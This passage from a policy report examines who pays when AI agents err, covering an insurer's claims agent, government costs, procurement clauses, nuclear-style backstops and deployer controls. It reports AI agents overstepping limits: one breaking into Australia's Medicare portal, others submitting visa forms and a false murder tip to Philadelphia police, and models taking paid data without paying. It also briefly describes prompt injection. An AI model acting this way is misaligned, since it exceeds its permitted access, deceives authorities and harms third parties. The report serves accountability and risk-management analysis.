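| Carrier covers AI mistakes | $250,000 | Up to $200,000 | The rest |
| Supplier's cap rises to $5 million | Nothing to $5 million | Nothing to $5 million | Nothing |
| Supplier indemnifies the insurer for the agent's mistakes | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

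A higher cap helps the insurer less than it seems to, because the insurer must still prove that the supplier did something wrong and that the contract does not exclude the loss. An indemnity for the agent's mistakes would avoid both problems. Anthropic's terms exempt indemnities from the cap, so if Anthropic added agents' mistakes to the claims it covers, it could owe the whole $5 million unless an exclusion applied. That helps explain why suppliers limit the indemnity to intellectual property. An indemnity for the agent's mistakes would also leave the insurer with little reason to have a person check the refusals.

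These figures assume that every household challenges its refusal. If 100 of the 250 families believe the agent and give up, they bear $2 million of the loss, plus the cost of repairs the insurer should have paid for. The insurer then pays only $3 million for the delay, and neither it nor the supplier has a financial reason to find the families who gave up. California's insurance regulator could make the insurer reopen their claims, but only if it learned of the mistake.

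## What governments bear

When an AI agent makes a costly mistake for a private company, the company or its insurer usually bears the loss. Governments buy the same models and can lose money the same way, but they also face losses that companies do not. Agents stray onto government websites, public services deal with the aftermath of accidents, and victims turn to the state when the company responsible cannot pay. These losses have been small so far, but no government appears to have recovered any of them from a developer.

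### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

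| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
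| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that this was "not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then the company had confirmed its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

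The Australian government and OpenAI each paid for their own work. Services Australia's security staff checked the report and repaired the flaw, and its operations centre worked on the case overnight. The government also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, which had affected more than 100 organisations worldwide. Neither side appears to have announced any compensation.

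In OpenAI's defence, the flaw existed before its agent found it, and a criminal might never have reported it. But OpenAI did not disclose it for at least 29 days, during which anyone else could have used it. Kwon described the breach as unsophisticated and suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, since other people's agents will find the same weaknesses, but it would leave taxpayers paying for defences against a risk that developers are increasing.

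### Visa forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic's incidents did less damage and took longer to come to light. Its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's public website, and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Accounts of the dates conflict. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the New York Times, puts the applications between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. If the official is right, the department learned of most of them more than a year after they were submitted.

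On 18 July 2026, during a test on randomly chosen websites, another Claude model found a page asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. It submitted a tip saying it had seen someone matching the description in the area. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

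Anthropic said that cases like these had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for the direct damage, and again nobody appears to have paid anything. But the filter, not Anthropic, kept the tip from the detectives. A more convincing tip could have taken up their time or led them to question an innocent person. Anthropic's report also described two cases in which its models obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) does not say who lost that money, though this loss can at least be measured in money.

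Governments would struggle to recover their costs under existing law. American hacking law lets a victim claim the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, but only from somebody who meant to gain access, and neither company says it meant to. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give police false information, but the statute refers to "a person". Most of the expense is staff time that the public would have paid for anyway, so few agencies will think a lawsuit worthwhile.

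### Who decides how the state may use a model

As a customer, a government can set terms in advance. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may limit how the government uses its model, and the answer affects who is responsible when a use causes harm.

In February Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*). After talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

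The courts split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

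Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant a rehearing. Until a court rules otherwise, defence contractors cannot use Claude for work the order covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude risk breaching their contracts and losing service. These contractors had no part in the dispute and have no obvious way to recover the cost of switching from either side.

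Limits on use are among the few safeguards that a supplier keeps after the sale. If the state can make a supplier drop them, it gains control over the decisions they would have prevented, but it may not pay for any resulting harm. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor usually escapes liability for a design defect in military equipment if it followed reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and if it warned of any dangers it knew about. No court appears to have decided whether an order to remove a safeguard from a model would count as such a specification. If it did, an injured bystander might have to bear the loss, because the supplier could be protected from a lawsuit and the government has broad immunity for military decisions.

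### What public contracts say about losses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, tried to use contracts to settle how the government may use AI. A week after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the GSA published a draft clause for AI purchases. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". The advocacy group ARI strongly opposed that wording in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). The clause would also have overridden the seller's terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The GSA dropped the licence in June after criticism from industry, and the final clause took effect on 19 October.

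The final clause applies when an agency buys a system in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It gives agencies several things that Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms do not offer private customers:

- The contractor must report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.
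- The government can test the model for accuracy, bias and safety, and can suspend its use at any time.
- The system must give officials a reasonable way to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did.
- A firm that builds a service on somebody else's model remains responsible for meeting the clause, as The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains.

These terms concern information and control far more than money. If the government cancels an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor must pay to take the system out of service, but only up to 25% of the order's value, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The contractor promises only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy.

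A federal agency cannot give a supplier an open-ended indemnity, because it may not promise money that Congress has not approved. Indemnities like those private customers give OpenAI or Anthropic are therefore largely unenforceable against it. But under the government's standard terms for commercial products, the seller does not owe consequential damages for defects in items the government has accepted, unless there is an express warranty. If a federal agency had run the claims agent that cost the insurer $5 million, it would probably have recovered little more than the insurer did.

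People misinformed by a government chatbot can have less legal recourse than a company's customers. Jake Moffatt won a negligent misrepresentation claim against Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him. The law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation, so a similar claim against a federal agency would probably fail. People can usually appeal to get a benefit the agency wrongly refused, but they are unlikely to recover what the bad advice cost them.

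Anthropic and the GSA reached a new agreement on 27 October, despite the Pentagon's designation. It gives federal, state, local and tribal governments 40% off Claude with no minimum spend, and Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that it will save the public $1 billion. If the company's standard liability cap of one year's fees applies, the discount also reduces how much an agency can recover. An agency that would have paid $1 million now pays $600,000, and the most it could recover falls to $600,000 as well. Under an earlier offer of $1 per user, which was due to expire on 31 October, the same cap would have limited an agency with 5,000 users to $5,000.

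These contracts also protect a government only against its own suppliers. Services Australia was not using OpenAI's model when the agent broke in, and Philadelphia's police had not bought the model that wrote to them. A 72-hour reporting rule in a purchasing contract would therefore not have helped either agency.

### Emergencies and public testing

Some costs fall on the state regardless of contract terms. When the WannaCry computer worm hit hospitals in England in 2017, the health department estimated that it cost £92 million and led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. No AI model was involved, but a worm written by one would cost hospitals about as much. A wealthy developer might eventually repay some of the cost if investigators could trace the worm to its model.

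Governments also pay to look for dangers in AI models before they cause harm. The UK government committed an initial £100 million to the team that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, often before release. Developers provide access voluntarily, and taxpayers fund the institute. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover almost all of its budget from licence holders and applicants.

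Public funding of testing makes sense because a tester that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to criticise it. A compulsory fee set by law would avoid that problem, because no developer could withhold it after a bad result. Without a fee, developers get expert testing free and only have to cooperate. Under Illinois's SB 3444, agreeing to federal testing could also help a developer qualify for protection from lawsuits. In that case, the public would pay for the test and victims would lose their claim.

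### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of a state backstop for AI often point to nuclear power, where governments agreed decades ago to limit or share the cost of accidents that no operator could afford.

| System | What operators provide | What the state adds |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Price-Anderson Act) | $500 million of insurance for each site, then up to about $158 million per reactor from every operator: about $16 billion in all | No fixed sum; Congress undertakes to do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public |
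| Much of western Europe (Paris and Brussels conventions) | At least €700 million | Public money that brings the total to €1.5 billion |
| Japan | Unlimited liability, with ¥120 billion of insurance or other cover for each large site | Aid at the government's discretion |

Few large accidents have tested these schemes. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the American insurers about $71 million, well within the limits. By 2023 the Japanese government's estimate of the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including cleaning up and dismantling the plant, had reached ¥23.4 trillion, almost 200 times the required cover. The operator had unlimited legal liability but could not pay, so the state was still the last resort, as it would have been under a cap. The government advanced the money for compensation and took control of the company.

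Applying the American nuclear scheme to AI would not raise much money. If six developers each paid what a reactor owner pays, they would raise about $950 million. To match the $16 billion nuclear pool, each would have to contribute about $2.7 billion, which the richest could afford. Even $16 billion would cover only 8% of a $200 billion disaster, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

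The comparison fails more seriously on control. A reactor needs a licence, and inspectors can order it to shut down. In return for accepting the extreme risk, the state decides how much risk the operator may run. No frontier developer needs a licence to train a model. The US government can intervene in an emergency, as it did in June 2026. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two models after a national security order to block foreign users. But a sudden order is a poor substitute for routine inspection. If a government capped developers' liability without gaining powers like those it has over reactors, it would take on the risk while the companies decided how large it was.

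Nuclear accidents are also easier to trace and to price than AI accidents. A reactor stays in one place, so victims know whose it is, and European law makes only its operator liable. By contrast, an AI model can run in thousands of companies across many countries at once. Nuclear insurers can draw on decades of operating records, which AI insurers lack. A shared pool is less reliable if one disaster hurts every contributor, and a catastrophe caused by AI might do that by wrecking the industry's share prices.

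A government can end up paying for a disaster without any such scheme. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund, which paid about $7 billion to the injured and to families of the dead. AI developers have no promise of similar help, but they and their investors could reasonably expect it after a disaster, and that expectation weakens their reason to be careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused in September to support a liability waiver, but his refusal doesn't bind whoever holds power when a disaster happens.

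### Pushing the burden back

Some governments are trying to shift part of the cost back to developers. On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must report such incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent a repeat, and called the process "not optional". The Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* (RMF24) adds that the US government expected redress for those harmed and would not tolerate late reports.

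Jay Clayton, who heads the force, said on 17 October that he had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker, saying "If your product does that, you are responsible". His position goes further than the voluntary White House accord of September, which dealt with companies' internal controls.

However, the statement named no penalty and cited no law that requires a company to comply with the demand. Eight days later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the force was considering. Its recommendations are due by about 1 February 2027. The force also did not say how to value the harm, so an agency that spent 200 staff hours on an incident has no procedure for billing for that time.

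Enforcement would mostly have to rely on existing law. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, told an interviewer that it would work with the Justice Department and other agencies to apply current civil and criminal statutes (The News, *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*). The same article reports legal experts' warning that these statutes were not written for AI models. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate AI cases. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that this task force will also advise on ways to promote the technology "without burdensome regulation", which may conflict with making developers pay.

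Pressure has at least led to faster warnings. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when another OpenAI agent hacked a New South Wales government system around the end of September, the company told the state within 48 hours. OpenAI attributes the speed to its new real-time monitoring. Kwon also supported mandatory disclosure, which the Australian government is considering before it introduces AI safety legislation in 2027. Early notice can save an agency a good deal of money, because the agency can fix a flaw before a malicious attacker finds it.

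So far, though, governments have returned the duties of disclosure and repair to developers, but not the cost of the public response. For oil spills, the United States has a federal fund, financed largely by a tax on each barrel, that pays for the response immediately and then recovers the cost from the company responsible. A similar fund for AI would spare a city police department from having to sue a frontier developer over a few days' work. Kupor has suggested only the spending side of this arrangement, federal contingency money for dealing with AI risks. Taxpayers will provide that money unless Congress raises it from developers.

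## How an organisation can manage risks it did not design

After an accident, a deployer usually bears most of the loss, because its supplier's liability cap is low and its insurance may exclude AI, so it has good reason to prevent accidents itself. Whether it can add the controls it needs depends on the risk. Mistral says its customers can, while critics of the framework revisions doubt it.

### What a deployer can control, detect or neither

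| Deployer's position | Examples | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| It controls the risk | The agent's permissions, the data it receives, the tasks it gets, the people who check its work | Change them |
| It can detect the risk but not prevent it | An update that changes how the model reads a document; an AI feature that a supplier adds to existing software | Test, monitor, switch off |
| It can neither see nor fix the risk | A hidden flaw from training; stolen weights; a developer that loses control of a model in its own laboratory | Limit the damage, where it can |

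The logistics firm whose agent wiped a stranger's server could have prevented the accident by giving the agent access only to the broken data feed. It didn't need to know anything about the model's training. Restricting permissions also limits the harm from flaws nobody has found yet, because even a faulty model can't delete records if the agent has no permission to.

Limiting a model's permissions doesn't protect an organisation from a model it doesn't use, as in the Medicare breach, or from criminals who have stolen a developer's weights. The only protection against these threats is ordinary computer security, such as finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them.

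An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that lawmakers make deployers responsible for the risks of their own uses but not for systemic risks. One reason for this limit is that software suppliers have, in some settings, pushed risk management onto their users, which can make it less effective because the users lack practical control (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Many deployers also buy their agent from a third company that built it on a frontier developer's model. If the builder's additions make the agent significantly more capable than the underlying model, the builder is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can take on the legal duties of a system's provider without building anything, for example by repurposing a general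 chatbot to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate with the deployer.

### Standards to work from

In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and applies to any industry. It has four parts: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (understand each use and whom it affects), measure (test) and manage (act on the results). The govern part includes a section on suppliers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) picks out two pieces of NIST's advice from that section as especially valuable. Organisations should test third-party systems thoroughly, and they should seek to understand a system's training data, algorithms, assumptions and limitations. A deployer can do the testing alone, but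 following the other advice depends on what the developer will disclose, which for frontier models is often little.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation oversees its AI. It includes controls for dividing responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A supplier's certificate is evidence that the supplier has a process for managing AI, but it is little evidence of how often the supplier's model will misread an insurance claim.

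American banks have the longest experience with models they did not build. In 2011, regulators issued guidance on testing and overseeing models, and in April 2026 three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still think a bank should validate the product, or have an outsider do so, and keep checking that it is accurate and suits its purpose.

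But the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of that guidance because they consider it new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) recommends that examiners judge an AI system by what could go wrong and how much it does unsupervised, not by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

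Neither document is enforceable. A third, issued in 2023, covers suppliers of every kind. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that it stays in effect until regulators finish a looser replacement. The public can comment on the draft until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Under the draft, banks would still be liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities, Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes. Businesses outside banking can use all of this guidance as advice.

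### Finding out where the models are

An organisation's first measure is to list every use of AI, including AI features inside software it bought for another purpose, because it cannot protect itself from a model it doesn't know it uses. Law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes what a useful entry contains: the use, its owner, the supplier, the agent's permissions, how staff monitor it and what takes over if it fails. Mayer Brown suggests a separate entry for each agent that a supplier runs on the organisation's behalf.

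The list also reveals shared weaknesses. A company's customer chatbot, invoice checker and recruitment tool may come from different suppliers but run on the same developer's model, so one bad update could disrupt all three. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess this combined risk as well as the risk of each model alone.

Next, the organisation can decide which uses need the most attention. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the OCC's four illustrative tiers. In Tier 4, people control the system and it touches no exposed customer or financial data. In Tier 1, the system has significant autonomy and can affect customers or money. Examiners may also consider whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is and whether anyone can explain the result. A use can move up a tier without any change to the model, for example if the organisation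 lets a tool that summarised complaints for staff reply to customers.

### Reading what developers publish

For each important use, somebody should read the model's system card, the developer's latest risk report and any revision of its safety framework. These documents mainly concern catastrophes, and most of their contents won't change what a deployer does. A few passages should:

- If a system card reports that the model sometimes acted outside its permissions in tests, the deployer should tighten the permissions it enforces itself and not rely on written instructions.
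- If a developer drops a test or an outside audit, the deployer should run the test itself or ask what evidence replaces the audit.

Comparing the old and new texts of a developer's safety commitments, with a redline if one exists, is more reliable than reading the developer's own summary, which often leaves out many of the changes. But reading the commitments is not enough to learn about flaws in the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that people who find a flaw in a model lack a good way to tell everyone it affects, even though the same flaw often appears in other developers' models.

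### Testing the model on the organisation's own work

An organisation can test a model on its own work, which the developer will not have done. An insurer, for example, can collect past water-damage claims, have experienced staff agree on the right answers, and compare the model's answers with theirs. Real cases from last year are also harder for a model to recognise as a test than invented ones.

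The Federal Reserve advises banks to validate a model before its first use. A bank that urgently needs a model sooner should limit its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. A small firm might do this by having someone other than the person who bought the AI agent evaluate it.

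An organisation needs a larger test to rule out rarer mistakes. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. A clean result on 300 cases therefore suggests an error rate below 1%, while showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. Testing works well for common mistakes that do moderate harm, but few organisations can run enough cases to rule out a rare and ruinous one.

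Repeated testing also matters, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that one round of tests before launch may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with its prompts and its supplier's updates.

### Limiting what an agent can do

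If a mistake would be rare but ruinous, it is better to remove the agent's power to make it. The OCC suggests that a bank describe an agent's limits in testable terms. A description such as "helps customers with their accounts" is too vague to test. In Mayer Brown's example, a customer service agent may answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim. Under the OCC's approach, an examiner may count an action outside those limits as a failure even if it turned out well, because the next one might not.

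The organisation should enforce these limits in its own systems, for example by giving the agent a login that cannot issue refunds. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker because the model may not follow it. An attacker may also override it by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads (prompt injection).

Some risky actions are part of the job, so the organisation can require a person to approve them. Steptoe warns that naming a reviewer may not provide real oversight. The reviewer needs enough information to spot a mistake, the authority to stop it and time to do both.

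Experiments support the warning. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality to help them assess applicants. Those with the better AI relied on it too much, so they put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

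Human approval can still be useful, because a mediocre reviewer may catch some disasters the model would have caused. But the organisation should measure how well its reviewers do, for example by slipping known mistakes into their queue and counting how many they catch.

### Noticing when something changes

An agent can be online and answering quickly while making the wrong decisions, and ordinary system monitoring won't detect this. The organisation needs to track results, such as the share of claims the agent refuses or how often staff reverse its decisions, and investigate sudden changes.

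It also needs logs of the agent's instructions, the documents it read, the actions it took and the model version it used. Without them, the organisation may not be able to find the customers it harmed or show the supplier where the fault began. According to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), American regulators are asking banks whether they can track and audit an agent's decisions and stop it from exceeding its authority.

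Businesses that connect to a model through its programming interface can usually choose a particular dated version. Fixing the version lets them test a newer one before switching, which is the best defence against an update that changes the results without notice. But an old version may lack security improvements, and developers eventually retire it. The supplier may also still be able to change the filters and other software around the model. Someone using AI inside an ordinary office product may have no choice of version.

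The organisation should rerun its tests whenever the model, the prompt, the connected tools or the agent's permissions change. It should also run them on a schedule, in case the supplier changes something without saying so.

### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

American bank examiners have been asking whether banks have a "kill switch" and a contingency plan, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. An AI agent's kill switch should cut off its credentials, because that works even if the agent ignores an order to stop. Staff should practise using the switch, and someone authorised to use it without calling a meeting should always be available.

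Stopping the agent leaves its work undone, so the organisation needs a fallback. Another developer's model is a good fallback during an outage or if the supplier suspends the organisation's access. It is less reliable if the first model has a flaw, because the second may share it. People are the safer choice if the organisation still employs enough of them.

Existing plans for computer security incidents may not cover an agent's mistakes, which can happen without an intruder or an outage. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) advises banks to plan how they would suspend an agent, preserve its logs, reverse its actions, compensate customers and keep essential work going, and to rehearse the plan. The plan should also include telling the insurer promptly, because late notice can give the insurer a reason not to pay.

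Organisations that use no AI also need part of such a plan. A published security contact that somebody checks every day is a cheap way to hear from a developer whose agent has done something unintended.

### What to ask the supplier for

A deployer can use its contract to learn more about risks it can only detect, and to move some of the cost of those it can't see. The most useful terms are:

- notice before the supplier changes the model, its filters or the companies it relies on;
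- notice of incidents within a fixed number of hours, and help with investigating them;
- audit evidence, such as test summaries and outside assessors' reports, or a right to inspect;
- an indemnity, or a higher liability cap, for what the agent does outside its agreed limits.

Mayer Brown suggests writing the agent's permitted actions into the contract as a warranty. The parties could agree that the supplier must report every breach but pay compensation only for material ones. That would give the deployer an early warning even when it cannot claim compensation.

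Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms. American regulators acknowledge this in draft guidance on suppliers, which would let a bank accept a risk it lacks the bargaining power to reduce, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). For a small firm, the realistic response to a bad contract is to give the agent less important work. A firm that buys its agent from a builder may get better terms from the builder than from the frontier developer, and can ask how the builder checks the developer.

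### The claims agent, with controls

The claims agent that cost a Californian insurer $5 million shows what these measures are worth. The figures below are invented. In a normal week the agent handles 400 water-damage claims, of which 300 are valid. It refuses about 100, about two of them wrongly. After the supplier's update it refuses 150 a week, 50 of them wrongly, so over five weeks it wrongly refuses 250 claims. Each wrong refusal costs the insurer $20,000 through delay. An adjuster (an employee who assesses claims) costs $60 an hour and needs 20 minutes to review a refusal.

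| Measure | What the insurer does | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the uses | Records the agent's owner, supplier, version, permissions and fallback | Staff time |
| Read the documents | Has one manager read each new system card and framework | Staff time |
| Test | Has two adjusters agree the right answer to each of 600 past claims, half burst pipes and half slow leaks | $24,000 |
| Limit and approve | Lets the agent pay claims up to $10,000, but has an adjuster decide every refusal | $104,000 |
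| Log and monitor | Counts the refusals that adjusters reverse, and plants five wrong ones a week | $5,200 |
| Fix the version and retest | Reruns the 600 claims monthly and after each of six changes, at $1,000 a run | $18,000 |
| Stop and fall back | Returns all the claims to adjusters if they reverse eight refusals in a week | Only when used |
| Plan for incidents | Reopens every refusal since the last good test | Only when used |
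| Negotiate | Asks for 30 days' notice of changes | Lawyers' time |

The measures that can be priced cost $151,200 in the first year, three-quarters of what the insurer pays for the agent. Preventing eight wrong refusals would cover this cost. The reviews are the largest item and the easiest to justify, since a $20 review is worthwhile if one review in a thousand prevents a $20,000 mistake.

The insurer doesn't let the agent go live if it refuses more than six of the 300 valid claims in the test. The faulty update would refuse about 50, so an insurer that had kept the agent on a fixed version would discover the problem in testing, before any household did.

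Suppose instead that the supplier changes the model without notice, just after a monthly test. The agent now refuses about 30 claims each working day, ten of them wrongly. If the adjusters catch every mistake, they reach the limit of eight on the first day. If they catch half, they reach it on the second day, after about eight wrong refusals have got through. At $20,000 each, these would cost $160,000, but much less if the insurer reopened the claims before the mould spread. In normal operation, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in a thousand weeks.

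A fixed number also makes it harder for a manager to explain the problem away. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's savings has a reason to wait another week before acting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites research by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger on how routines that make a company efficient can filter out information about risk.

The fallback to human adjusters is the weak point. If an adjuster needs 40 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, 400 claims take 267 hours, a week's work for almost seven full-time employees. An insurer that bought the agent to replace those people no longer has them. It could pay a contractor to be on call or accept a backlog, but a backlog would cause some of the delay that the stop rule is supposed to prevent.

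The arithmetic also depends on the adjusters knowing the right answer, which they usually do with burst pipes. A deployer that uses a model for work its staff don't understand can't build the test or judge the results, so it can expect much less from these measures.

### How many organisations do this, and whether it helps

The survey evidence is partial, and the two surveys cited here predate much of the present use of agents. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees checked everything it produced before using it. About as many said employees checked a fifth of it or less. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), which covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters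 in October that adoption of AI is "often outpacing the ability to put the controls in place", though this is one adviser's impression.

Evidence on whether the measures reduce incidents is weaker still. IBM found that 13% of the organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI. The second figure is little evidence that access controls work unless we know how many of the other organisations also lacked them, since that share could be nearly as high. Banking regulators based their April guidance on supervisory experience and comments from the industry, which are useful but do not measure losses avoided.

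Better evidence might resemble the data available in computer security. The British government reports that organisations with its Cyber Essentials controls, a short list of basic protections, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that gap must exist because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the scheme. Insurers that now sell cover for AI agents could produce a similar comparison once they have enough customers and claims.

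Regulators could learn sooner which controls work. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the banking agencies would soon ask banks about their use of generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have done so yet. If the agencies asked each bank which controls it used and what had gone wrong, they could compare banks of similar size that use agents for similar work. They would need to ask more than once, because a bank that monitors its agents closely will at first report more mistakes than one that does not.
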